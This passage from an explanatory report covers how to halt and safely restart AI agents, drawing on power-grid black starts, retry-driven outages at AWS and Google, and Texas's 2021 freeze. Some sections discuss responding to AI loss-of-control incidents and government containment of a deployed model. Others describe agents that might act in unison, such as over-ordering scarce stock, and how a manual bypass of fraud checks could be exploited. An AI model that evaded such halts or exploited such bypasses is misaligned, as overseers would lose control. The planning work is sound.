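- the scheduling agent needs Claude, a pass, the outage system and the work-order system.

This list is a small dependency map, or dependency graph. To turn it into a restart order, planners pick a system that needs nothing else on the list, place it next in the order, and cross it out wherever another system needs it. They repeat this until every system has a place. Computer scientists call the result a topological order.

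Here the method places Claude first and then stops, because every remaining system is waiting for another. That always means there is a loop. To find it, staff can start with any remaining system and follow what each one is waiting for. Since the list is finite, they must eventually return to a system they have already passed, and the systems between the two visits form the loop. In this case, the scheduling agent is waiting for the outage system, which is waiting for the identity service, which is waiting for the fraud-check agent, which is waiting for the identity service. The identity service and the fraud-check agent form the loop, and the outage system is outside it but waiting for it to be resolved.

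Nobody would notice this loop in normal operation, because the fraud-check agent renews its pass every few hours while the old one still works, and both halves keep running. The loop causes a problem only after both have stopped, so asking staff whether everything works today won't reveal it.

The utility can break the loop by giving the identity service a manual mode, in which people do the fraud check. Before any emergency, managers choose the 12 accounts that a restart needs and store the instructions on paper. During the restart, two employees confirm the requests by calling known numbers. If each check takes one person three minutes, the pair can approve 40 accounts an hour and finish the 12 in 18 minutes. Approving all 3,000 of the company's accounts would take 75 hours, so manual mode should be used only for the restart, just as a black-start unit first powers the next station instead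 of the whole city.

With manual mode, there is an order in which the items can be restarted. The times below are invented and assume that staff start each item as soon as its requirements are met.

| System | What it needs | Minutes to start | Ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to Claude | Nothing else on the list | 5 | 5 minutes |
| Identity service, manual mode | Nothing else on the list | 20 | 20 minutes |
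| Fraud-check agent | Claude; a manual pass | 10 | 30 minutes |
| Identity service, normal mode | Fraud-check agent | 5 | 35 minutes |
| Work-order system | A manual pass | 15 | 35 minutes |
| Outage system | A manual pass | 30 | 50 minutes |
| Scheduling agent | Claude; a normal pass; outage and work-order systems | 10 | 60 minutes |

The slowest chain runs from manual mode through the outage system to the scheduling agent. Starting the outage system ten minutes faster would bring the scheduling agent back ten minutes sooner, while speeding up the fraud-check agent would save no time overall.

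Manual mode is also a way around a security check, so an attacker might cause an outage to use it. The utility can limit this risk by having manual passes expire after a few hours and give access only to the systems being restarted. Once the fraud-check agent is back, it should examine every manual approval. For a company that has to restart hundreds of accounts, simple fraud rules in ordinary software would be a good alternative to manual approval.

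### Starting several organisations

In a national restart, the first agents to return should be those that other services need in order to start. An agent that issues security certificates for hundreds of firms might return before a hospital's appointment agent, even though the hospital seems more important, as long as the hospital's fallback is working. If a fallback is close to failing, officials may have to restart the agent it replaces sooner. Once the agents that other services need are running, those with the weakest fallbacks should follow.

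Organisations could also restart as islands. The utility would run its scheduling agent with only its own systems, while people handled orders to outside suppliers. Before reconnecting it to a supplier's agent, staff at both companies would compare open orders. If the utility had 12 orders and the supplier had 11, they would find the missing one first. Otherwise, either agent might try to correct the difference by buying or cancelling a transformer. This comparison serves the same purpose as matching two islands' frequencies, although no single reading can confirm that the records agree.

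### Whether restarting already depends on AI

The Iberian restoration is the best evidence about grids, and it suggests that they can still restart without AI agents. According to the Spanish log, the recovery relied on foreign connections, hydroelectric stations, thermal units and people switching equipment. From what is known, utilities also seem to use agents more for paperwork and advice than for controlling circuit breakers. If a scheduling agent had been planning the crews' trips to substations that day, losing it would probably have slowed the last stage but not prevented the recovery.

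The rules predate AI agents, so they offer little reassurance about future restarts. British Columbia made this version of EOP-005 mandatory in October 2020, according to NERC. Under its list of required contents, a company's restoration plan could describe every generator and cranking path without disclosing that an agent now approves the operators' logins.

Safety improvements can also create new dependencies. For example, the Spanish committee proposes studying whether to install AI-based firewalls in industrial networks. Such a firewall could protect a substation's remote controls, but if its model ran in a distant data center, a blackout might cut the connection and leave the firewall blocking the commands needed to restore power. Running the model on site, or letting staff switch to fixed rules, would avoid this.

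There is less public evidence about communication networks and data centers. Facebook's engineers recovered from its 2021 outage by hand, but that was before companies used today's agents to diagnose faults and change settings. A company that has since given this work to agents may or may not have kept the tools and skills to do it by hand. Data centers running AI models need the grid and the network, so the safe order is electricity first, then networks, data centers, models and agents. This order works only if none of the earlier stages needs an agent.

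To find out whether a grid can restart without AI, regulators could ask, for each step of a restoration plan, which AI systems must be running and what staff will do without them. Operators could then check the answers by carrying out each step with those systems switched off. Until they have, it is fair to say that grids can probably restart without AI, but the same should not be assumed of data centers.

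### Where the comparison with generators fails

Engineers know fairly well how much power a generator can produce and how quickly, and they can measure whether it is doing so. The stations that failed to black start in Spain show that this knowledge is imperfect, but their failure was easy to see because they did not deliver stable power. By contrast, a restarted AI agent can make bookings that look normal but are wrong.

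Grid operators can also measure balance continuously, because the frequency shows at once whether an island has too little generation. The utility has no similar reading for its agents, so it has to watch several imperfect signs, such as how many bookings dispatchers reject and whether crews find the job they expected.

A failed restart usually does less damage on a grid than with AI agents. An agent that fails ten minutes after restarting may leave wrong messages and duplicate payments to undo. When the Moroccan supply cut out, grid operators lost the southern island and had to rebuild it, but they had no such errors to reverse.

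The largest difference is that an agent, unlike a power station, needs information about what happened while it was off. Suppose the scheduling agent had 40 open jobs when the halt began, and over three days dispatchers finished 31 and cancelled four. If the agent resumed from its old list, it could send crews to those 35 jobs and would miss any faults reported since. Staff should therefore first enter the dispatchers' paper records into the work-order system and build the agent's new list from that, using its saved memory only to investigate differences. They should also tell it about changes that no job list contains, such as a closed road, a new safety rule or a crew member who is now on leave.

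## Preventing a second failure as demand returns

An agent that restarts in the right order, with an accurate job list, can still fail under its backlog, especially if people and programs that got no answer during the halt try again. Services can therefore stay down for hours after engineers repair the original fault. Grid operators have long dealt with a similar problem, because homes use more electricity than usual when power returns after an outage.

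### Cold load pickup

Suppose 1,000 homes each have a 3-kilowatt air conditioner that runs a third of the time. The thermostats switch independently, so about 333 units run at any moment and together draw 1 megawatt (MW). After a long outage on a hot day, every house is warm, so all 1,000 units start at once and draw 3 MW. Engineers call this surge cold load pickup. Demand falls again as the houses cool and the thermostats drift out of step.

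*A Data-Driven Framework for Assessing Cold Load Pick-up Demand in Service Restoration* (Bu, Dehghanpour and colleagues, 2018) used smart meter data from the US Midwest to compare demand after 19 outages with an estimate of what it would have been without them. In most cases, demand was between 2 and 3.4 times as high as the estimate.

European figures are lower. Timmermann, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Load Behavior During Power Restoration*, use a formula that other researchers fitted to 31 reconnections in Austria and Germany:

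`demand = normal demand × (1 + 0.63 × e^(−t/13))`

Here *t* is the number of minutes since reconnection. Demand starts 63% above normal, and the excess falls to 23% after 13 minutes and about 6% after 30 minutes. The American surges may be larger partly because those data cover only homes.

The surge can exceed the highest demand a local line normally carries, which can delay restoration and sometimes damage equipment. *Evaluating the Magnitude and Duration of Cold Load Pick-up* (2016) recommends reconnecting each line in sections. The size of a section depends on the generators available. The grid operator PJM's restoration manual (2026) gives rules of thumb for how much load a generator can take on at once: 5% of its rating for a steam unit that burns fossil fuel, 15% for a hydroelectric unit and 25% for a gas turbine. A 100 MW gas turbine can therefore take on 25 MW. If demand returns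 at 2.5 times its usual level, operators should connect a block that normally draws 10 MW and let it settle before adding another.

Two more warnings in the manual apply well beyond electricity. Some customers' lines have relays that disconnect them automatically when the grid's frequency drops. PJM advises against reconnecting these lines early, because small disturbances would keep cutting them off. It also warns that customers who keep calling to ask when the power will return can overload the telephone network that the repair work needs.

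### Metastable failure

Computers can overload a service by calling back too. Bronson and colleagues described the pattern in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after its original cause has gone. The usual loop runs like this:

1. A fault or a rush of requests makes a service slow to reply.
2. Programs waiting for a reply reach their time limit and send the request again.
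3. The service now has the original and the copy to deal with, and spends part of its time answering requests that nobody is waiting for.
4. Replies become slower still, so more programs reach their time limit. This continues even after the fault or the rush is over.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them, and the most common duration was four to ten hours. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade were metastable failures. The sample consists mostly of failures serious enough for a public report, so it shows that metastable failures can be severe but not how often they happen.

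Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, thought that Bronson and colleagues overstated how new the idea was. He pointed out that people in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well (Brooker, 2021). That is encouraging for anyone planning a restart, since hospitals and utilities may have staff who recognise the pattern under another name.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a more substantial criticism in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*. They argue that engineers who treat the problem as overload turn requests away, when the underlying fault is often the order in which the service does its work. They simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per step and normally received 30. It recovered by itself after a small surge, but after a larger one its backlog grew without end, even though new requests had returned to 30 per step.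 The failure disappeared when programs waited longer before each successive retry. It also disappeared, without the extra waiting, when the server handled original requests before retries.

### The backlog sum

Suppose the utility's scheduling agent receives 80 tasks an hour on an ordinary day and can handle 100. After a 10-hour halt in which nobody does its work, 800 tasks are waiting. New tasks keep arriving, so only 20 tasks' worth of capacity an hour is left for the backlog:

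`hours to clear = tasks waiting ÷ (capacity − demand) = 800 ÷ (100 − 80) = 40`

A 10-hour halt therefore causes 40 more hours of delays, even if the restart goes perfectly.

Now suppose that people and programs resend their waiting tasks, which raises demand by 30%, to 104 tasks an hour. The backlog then grows by four tasks an hour and never clears, because it keeps causing more retries. Before the halt, the agent handled the same underlying demand of 80 tasks an hour without difficulty.

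| Situation | Waiting at restart | Backlog cleared per hour | Hours to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The basic case | 800 | 20 | 40 |
| Normal demand is 90 an hour | 900 | 10 | 90 |
| Dispatchers handled 30 an hour during the halt | 500 | 20 | 25 |
| They did, and handle 20 an hour after the restart | 500 | 40 | 12.5 |
| Basic case, with 30% more demand from retries | 800 | −4 | Never |

Spare capacity matters more than anything else in the table. The agent's managers would be wise to keep the dispatchers on for a day after the agent returns, even though sending them home sooner looks like an obvious way to save money.

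According to Huang and colleagues, a service can recover by itself only if normal demand stays below its capacity divided by the most that retries can multiply the work. In the example, that limit is 100 ÷ 1.3, or about 77 tasks an hour, so the agent is slightly too busy at 80. If every program could retry twice, the work could triple and the limit would fall to 33. Few companies would leave two-thirds of their capacity idle to guard against a rare event, which is why many services are deliberately run in the vulnerable range.

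The utility can break the loop by having the agent accept no more than 100 tasks an hour and give everyone else a time to come back. Accepted tasks finish promptly, so nobody resends them, and senders with a definite time have less reason to keep asking. The agent has the same real work to do but stops spending its time on duplicates. If the retries stop, demand falls back to 80 tasks an hour and the backlog clears in 40 hours.

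Refusing a task must take much less work than doing it, or the software that refuses tasks will overload next. Some senders will also resend tasks before the time they are given, so the agent program should check each task's reference number and drop any task it already holds.

### Amazon's servers in October 2025

DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use, failed at 11:48 pm Pacific time on October 19, 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two copies of an automated program interfered with each other and left the database's internet address blank. Engineers restored the address at 2:25 am. Customers' existing servers in the affected region had kept running, but customers could not start new ones normally until 1:50 pm, more than 11 hours after the repair.

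AWS manages its physical servers with software that holds a "lease" on each one. To keep the leases, the software checks every server every few minutes, which requires the DynamoDB database. During the outage the leases gradually expired, and AWS could not place new work on a server without one. When the database came back, the software tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue, which AWS calls "congestive collapse".

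The company had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 am, after trying several other remedies, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines that ran the management software. The restarts emptied those machines' queues. By 5:28 am every server had a lease again.

That success moved the backlog to the next system, which sends network settings to new servers. It soon fell behind, so customers could start a server but not connect to it. The software that checks servers' health tested some before their settings had arrived. As a result, working equipment alternately failed and passed its checks, and the software kept withdrawing it and putting it back, which left some customers short of capacity. At 9:36 am engineers turned off part of this automatic response.

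Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a similar pattern at a gaming company, where the number of active servers swung up and down. Automatic safeguards designed for normal conditions can make a recovery worse, like the relays that PJM advises leaving until later.

Engineers began to relax the limits on incoming work at 11:23 am and took almost two and a half hours to remove them. AWS has since promised to adjust such limits to the length of the queue and to test how its server-management software recovers at large scale.

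### Google Cloud's slowest region

Google Cloud had a similar problem on June 12, 2025, but mainly in its larger regions. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation of the original fault. Google had added code to Service Control, the program that checks whether each customer request is allowed. The code lacked proper error handling and did not run until a policy change triggered it that day. The change contained blank fields, which made Service Control crash repeatedly around the world.

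According to Google's report, reposted by the ticketing software company Ventrata, engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty part everywhere within 40. Smaller regions began to recover first, but in us-central1, a large region in Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all had to read.

BTW Media's *One policy every region* attributes this to the lack of "randomized exponential backoff", which makes each program wait longer after every failed attempt, with random variation so that they don't all return together. Just over two hours after the outage began, GitLab's *Incident Review* recorded that everywhere except us-central1 had recovered, though GitLab was still working through a backlog of customers' jobs. The incident ended at 6:18 pm Pacific, almost seven and a half hours after it started, according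 to CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage*.

The large region had the same bug as the small ones and received the same fix, but it recovered later because more programs were trying to start at once. A large AI provider could likewise take longer to return to service than a small one after an identical halt.

### Delta after the CrowdStrike update

Undoing a bad change quickly may do little for machines that have already received it. CrowdStrike says it withdrew its faulty security update of July 19, 2024 after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers had been affected by then. They crashed as they started up, usually before they could download the correction. Staff had to start many of them in a repair mode and delete a file by hand, often after looking up a separate key for an encrypted disk.

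Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main US rivals recovered sooner. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said a crew-tracking tool could not process the number of changes the shutdown had caused. Delta had aircraft and crews but struggled to match them. Each cancellation can leave a crew in the wrong city, which puts later flights at risk and creates more changes to process, so the backlog may have partly sustained itself.

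The companies disagreed about why Delta fared worse. Bastian blamed the airline's unusually heavy use of both Microsoft and CrowdStrike products. Microsoft's lawyers replied that Delta had apparently not modernised its systems as its competitors had. Both sides were preparing for a legal dispute, so neither explanation is neutral. Under either explanation, repairing the computers was only part of the recovery. The utility's scheduling agent does much the same job as the tool that fell behind.

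### A ramp for restarting agents

A ramp brings work back in steps, as grid operators reconnect customers in blocks. It starts after someone has decided that the agents may return to service, and it controls how fast they return.

The utility could allow its scheduling agent 25 tasks an hour at first, then 50, 75 and 100. It would move up a step once the agent had kept pace for an hour, with few duplicate tasks and few bookings that dispatchers had to reject. If the queue of accepted tasks started to grow, the utility would drop back a step. Dispatchers would have to keep handling the rest of the work, and the backlog would probably keep growing during the first hour. That delay is worth accepting because the utility could discover a remaining fault at 25 tasks an hour instead of 100.

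Random delays keep agents from all logging in at once. Suppose 1,000 agents try to log in at the same time to a service that can handle 20 logins a second, and each gives up after ten seconds. About 200 get in, and the other 800 try again together. If each agent instead picks a random moment in the next ten minutes, the service receives fewer than two logins a second on average. Agents that still fail should wait about one minute before retrying, then two, then four, with some random variation each time.

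Quotas determine which work goes first. During its recovery, AWS held back background jobs so that requests someone was waiting on could go first. The utility would put fallen lines and hospitals first. If a tenth of the agent's tasks are dangerous, it could clear the 80 in the backlog, and those that arrived meanwhile, in under an hour. It should still reserve a small share of its capacity for routine jobs, which might otherwise wait indefinitely.

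A model provider has a harder time setting priorities, because many customers would mark every request urgent if asked. It could instead agree with each customer, before any halt, on a fixed allowance of urgent requests, and give hospitals and utilities larger allowances.

Staff need to sort old tasks before the agent receives them. They can discard a text message with Tuesday's estimated repair time if it is still waiting on Thursday. They need to recheck a three-day-old report of a fallen line, because the line may still be live even if the caller has given up. If 300 of the 800 waiting tasks are obsolete, the backlog clears in 25 hours instead of 40.

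Agents also create work for one another. The scheduling agent books a crew, which prompts a parts agent to order a cable, which prompts a supplier's agent to propose a new delivery date, which sends the scheduling agent back to change the booking. If each task leads to a steady average number of further tasks for the same group of agents, and that number is below one, the total is:

`total tasks = outside tasks ÷ (1 − further tasks per task)`

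If 80 tasks an hour arrive from outside and each task leads to an average of 0.1 more, the group has about 89 tasks an hour to do. If each leads to 0.3 more, the group has about 114, which exceeds a capacity of 100 even if nobody outside retries anything. During the ramp, each request should therefore carry a count of how many agents have passed it on, and should wait for a person after one or two steps. This would slow down some useful work, so the utility could raise the limit as the backlog shrinks.

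Engineers can estimate some of these numbers with models. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulations and emulated services to predict when a service is vulnerable. Its example is deliberately simple, and a network of agents from several companies would be much harder to model. But even a rough model could show whether an agent that normally runs at 80% of its capacity has enough spare capacity to recover.

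### When thousands of agents react alike

Random delays change when agents act but not what they decide. After a long halt, thousands of agents may find the same changed conditions, such as low stocks, late deliveries and angry customers. If many of them run on the same model with similar instructions, they may respond in the same way.

Suppose a manufacturer has 50 transformers in stock, and the agents of 200 utilities each decide to order two as a precaution. Two is a sensible number for any one utility, but together they order 400. The manufacturer's agent then announces a shortage, and the utilities' agents respond by ordering more. Spreading the orders over a day would protect the manufacturer's website but would not reduce the number of transformers ordered.

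Cold load pickup, the surge in demand when power returns after an outage, fades because houses cool at different speeds and their heaters stop switching on at the same time. AI agents may continue to act in unison if they keep reading the same news and reasoning about it in the same way. It is uncertain how closely they would agree in practice, because their instructions, tools and local records differ. Testing a few hundred copies on the same imagined shortage would give a rough estimate.

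Restarting in small groups helps if each group can see what the previous one did. The manufacturer could take orders from 20 utilities at a time and publish its remaining stock after each group. The first group would order 40 transformers, and the second would see that only ten were left. The second group's agents might still try to order two per utility, so the manufacturer also needs a limit per customer and a person who can reserve the last few for a utility with a hospital without power.

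## Testing the plan before it is needed

Nobody has halted and restarted a whole country's AI agents, so planners need another way to find out whether their plan would work. Similarly, most grid operators will never have to restart a dead grid, but they still test the equipment and rehearse the procedures. A freeze in Texas in February 2021 showed that those tests could miss a lot.

### How close Texas came to a blackout

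ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, came within five minutes of a possible total blackout on February 15, 2021. US grids normally run at 60 hertz. The official inquiry, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), reconstructed the night:

- Shortly after midnight, power stations were failing faster than ERCOT could make up for them.
- At 1:20 am ERCOT told local grid companies to cut off 1,000 megawatts (MW) of demand.
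- At 1:51 am, despite further cuts, the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz. This started a nine-minute timer on equipment that protects generators from damage.
- At 1:55 am the frequency rose above 59.4 hertz again. The timer had run for four minutes and 23 seconds.
- By 2:02 am the frequency was back to normal. ERCOT had ordered cuts of 10,500 MW.

If the timer had run out, about 17,000 MW of generation, more than a quarter of what was running, would have disconnected. The cuts saved the grid, but some people had no power for four days. At least 210 people died during the freeze, most of them for reasons connected to the power cuts.

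A black start would have been difficult. ERCOT had designated 28 generators for restarting the grid, and six of them were out of action or impaired when the danger was greatest. Over the whole freeze, 82% of the 28 failed, would not start or ran at reduced output at some point. They did not all fail at once, so more than the remaining 18% would have been available at any one time. But restoring all of Texas could take days or weeks, according to ERCOT's *Grid Insights Black Start* (2025), and the generators would have had to keep running through the cold.

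All 28 used natural gas as their main fuel. The emergency cuts also disconnected some gas production and processing sites, because most of these sites were not on the lists of customers to protect. Cutting demand was the right response to the falling frequency, but it reduced the fuel supply to power stations.

### How operators test black-start units

Texas had a testing program for these generators. FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) describes four tests:

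- Every year, the unit must start without help from the ERCOT grid.
- Every three years, it must energise a power line.
- Every three years, it must also supply some demand and remain stable.
- Every five years, it must start the largest motor that the next power station needs.

Grid companies and power stations also rehearse a restart together each year on a simulator that models the real Texas network.

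These tests still left gaps. One owner reported that its black-start unit could not start without electricity from a utility, although the unit could draw on more than one grid. Another unit could not start on its stored oil without burning gas first. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) found the same weakness elsewhere in the United States. About half of the gas-fired units it surveyed could use a backup fuel, but few owners had tested starting their units on that fuel. During a storm in December 2022, more than 150 designated black-start units had outages.

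The utility should cancel every pass before it tests a restart, preferably on a copy of the system. While old passes still work, a test won't reveal a loop like the one between the utility's identity service and its fraud-check agent. In a 2011 filing, New York's grid operator, NYISO, set a similar condition by requiring a gas turbine to start from cold, cut off from outside power, and then to start another turbine.

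### What GridEx rehearses

Every two years, NERC's information-sharing center stages GridEx, a simulated attack on the North American grid. In November 2023, more than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations took part, including gas and telecoms companies. They rehearsed both the response to the attack and the measures needed to restore the grid, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. APPA (2025), the association of publicly owned US utilities, reports that the next exercise, in November 2025, involved more than 370 organisations.

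Executives also hold a separate discussion, which in 2023 led to recommendations on backup voice and data links, running energy markets through long disruptions, and coordination between government and industry, according to Daily Energy Insider. The recommendation on backup links was sound, since communication failures slowed Spain's recovery from its April 2025 blackout. But the weakness remained after it was identified. In NERC's 2025 study, only one black-start unit reported having a satellite link to its main fuel suppliers. Most relied on landlines, email and web services, which could fail in a large blackout.

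### Why the parts need testing together

Suppose the utility's plan has six steps: verify the halt order, stop the agents, hand their work to dispatchers, restart the systems in order, rebuild the job list, and clear the backlog. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all six work is:

`0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74`

The plan would fail about one time in four, even though each step looked reliable. For the plan to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to work 99.1% of the time.

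Failures are rarely independent. If the same staff shortage disrupts several steps, those steps tend to fail on the same days, and the plan may succeed more than 74% of the time. Shared causes make backups less reliable, however, because a backup tends to fail along with the system it is meant to replace. Hospitals that share an AI provider have this problem. So did the black-start units in Texas, which were partly backups for one another but used the same fuel and were exposed to the same weather.

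Testing each step separately also misses faults in how the steps interact. The utility might test one day that it can cancel the agent's credentials, and another day that dispatchers can use the schedule optimizer. If the dispatchers' screen connects through the agent's account, both tests succeed, but in a real halt, canceling the credentials locks the dispatchers out of the optimizer.

Full rehearsals can reveal faults like this but can't prove that a plan is reliable. After four clean rehearsals, held twice a year for two years, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% would take 59 clean rehearsals, or about 30 years at that rate. It makes more sense to test individual steps often, rehearse the whole plan occasionally, and judge each rehearsal by whether staff fix the faults it reveals.

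### Discussions, drills and live switch-offs

| Exercise | What people do | What it can find | What it can miss | Risk and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Managers talk through a halt | Disputed authority, missing phone numbers | Passwords that don't work; how slowly people do the job | A few hours of staff time |
| Technical drill on a subset | Engineers stop and restart a few agents, or a copy of the system | Unlisted accounts, circular dependencies | Overload, and effects on other companies | Days of preparation; little risk to customers if the copy is fully separate |
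| Live switch-off | A region or sector suspends agents that are doing real work | Lost skills, backlogs, unknown dependence | Conditions worse than those on the day | Extra staff, delayed service and possible harm |

Facebook has long run "storm" drills, in which it takes a live service, data center or whole region offline. Santosh Janardhan credited them with helping engineers manage the returning load after the 2021 outage. But the company had never rehearsed the failure behind that outage, the loss of the network that links all its data centers.

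The utility could start with a small drill, suspending its scheduling agent for two hours on an ordinary weekday, when 80 tasks arrive each hour. Six dispatchers who are out of practice might handle 35 tasks in the first hour, while they find out where the crews are, and 57 in the second, leaving 68 tasks waiting. If the dispatchers stay on while the utility restarts the agent at 25 tasks an hour, then 50, then 75, the backlog clears in just under three hours. The whole drill takes about five hours, and the delays fall on routine jobs as long as dispatchers take the dangerous ones first.

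A regional switch-off is safer than a national one because neighboring regions can help, but it can't show what would happen if those regions were halted too. Switching off a single sector would show whether every bank was counting on the same substitute model, but not how a hospital would cope if it lost both its own agents and its supplier's. After a few successful drills, regulators could therefore suspend agents in two connected sectors of one city at the same time.

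Accidental outages can provide similar evidence without the added risk, often under worse conditions than a planner would dare to create. When a model becomes unavailable, a regulator could ask its users how long they took to notice, what they used instead and when they returned to normal.

### Emergency exercises for AI

No AI exercise is as well documented as GridEx. CISA held an early tabletop exercise in June 2024, in which government agencies and companies talked through a cyber incident involving an AI system. It is unclear how far later government and company exercises have gone, or whether any has rehearsed bringing suspended agents back.

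In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that AI developers write escalation procedures and practice them regularly. Their recommendations cover detection, escalation and containment but have no separate category for restarting, so an exercise based only on those categories would end before the restart.

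A broader approach is to plan for what a government must be able to do across many emergencies, without predicting which will happen. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. The paper compares capabilities against four kinds of scenario: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. For each capability and scenario, raters judge whether the capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then score its benefits and side effects.

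In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 capabilities and judged that governments would need to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 independently worked 95% of the time, all 12 would work at once only about 54% of the time. But at most two people rated each capability, and the team describes the results as illustrative. The study also does not test what any government can do.

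The most practical recommendation from the pilot is to choose a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance, because coordination was useful in most scenarios. Britain could do this work through its National Capabilities Assessment. The 2026 assessment covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities, but according to Mengesha and colleagues it lacks a set of AI scenarios.

AWS has more specific guidance for individual companies. It recommends that operators of AI agents talk through their manual procedures every quarter and carry them out twice a year on a system separate from live work. The written instructions should include criteria for returning to automation, but the drills rehearse the manual work, so a company could follow this advice without ever practicing the return. Gene Kim's quick recovery from the loss of Fable 5 suggests that even an unfinished rehearsal may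 help.

### Four measures of readiness

A planner could publish four results from each live drill. This proposal is based on what went wrong in the cases above and in June 2026, and no regulator has adopted it as a standard. The example figures are invented.

| Measure | How to calculate it | The utility's result | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | From the order to the last successful action by any agent it covers | 16 minutes | Staff knew the date and were waiting |
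| Share of agents accounted for | Agents confirmed stopped, divided by the estimated total | 46 of about 50, or 92% | The total omits agents that are hard to find |
| Hours of fallback | How long people kept the service above its minimum level | 2 hours shown, 72 planned | Tired staff may not manage the other 70 |
| Time to safe return | From permission to restart until agents handle normal demand with no backlog or new halt | 3 hours, after a 2-hour halt | A longer halt leaves a larger backlog and expired passes |

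For comparison, Anthropic took four hours and 38 minutes to cut off Fable 5 after receiving the government's letter. No comparable figures exist for the other three measures, which is a good reason to start collecting them.

The utility could improve some of these results without becoming safer, by abandoning open tasks to stop faster or skipping checks to restart sooner. An inspector should therefore also count the tasks that nobody picked up and the errors made after the restart. The inspector should come from outside the utility and choose the day of the test. Under a NYISO tariff, representatives of the grid operator and the local utility may watch black-start tests, but the tests count even if they don't attend. This saves money, but when no representative attends, only the generator's owner sees whether the test succeeded.

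### Whether drills help attackers or harm customers

Publishing weaknesses could help attackers. Mengesha and colleagues reply that their list of capabilities describes what governments do, not how to attack them, and that a capable adversary could work out the gaps anyway. This is persuasive for a national list but less so for a hospital, where the details useful to an attacker include which account bypasses the fraud check and how long the paper system lasts. Regulators could publish results by sector and give the details only to the organisations that have to fix the weaknesses.

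Too much secrecy also causes failures. Texas had a group that coordinated black starts with gas companies, but confidentiality rules restricted who could attend its meetings. FERC and NERC concluded that admitting everyone needed for a restart could improve coordination. An attacker might learn something from a wider meeting, but even without an attacker, a restart can fail if a gas company doesn't know that a power station relies on it.

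A live drill is also a convenient time to attack, because staff are busy and may mistake a real fault for part of the exercise. The utility can keep the date private, leave its security agents running, and agree on a phrase that means "this is real." It should also be able to end the drill within minutes if a storm arrives.

The stronger objection is that testing can harm customers. FERC and NERC accept that fuller black-start tests may be unwise where they would cut off power to homes. Planners can avoid much of this harm by hiding an agent's answers from staff instead of switching it off. On a hospital ward, nurses could work from paper for a morning while the agent kept running, and a supervisor watching its output would step in if the nurses missed something urgent. This tests how well the nurses work without the agent but not the shutdown or the restart, so the hospital would still need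 to rehearse those on a copy of its system.
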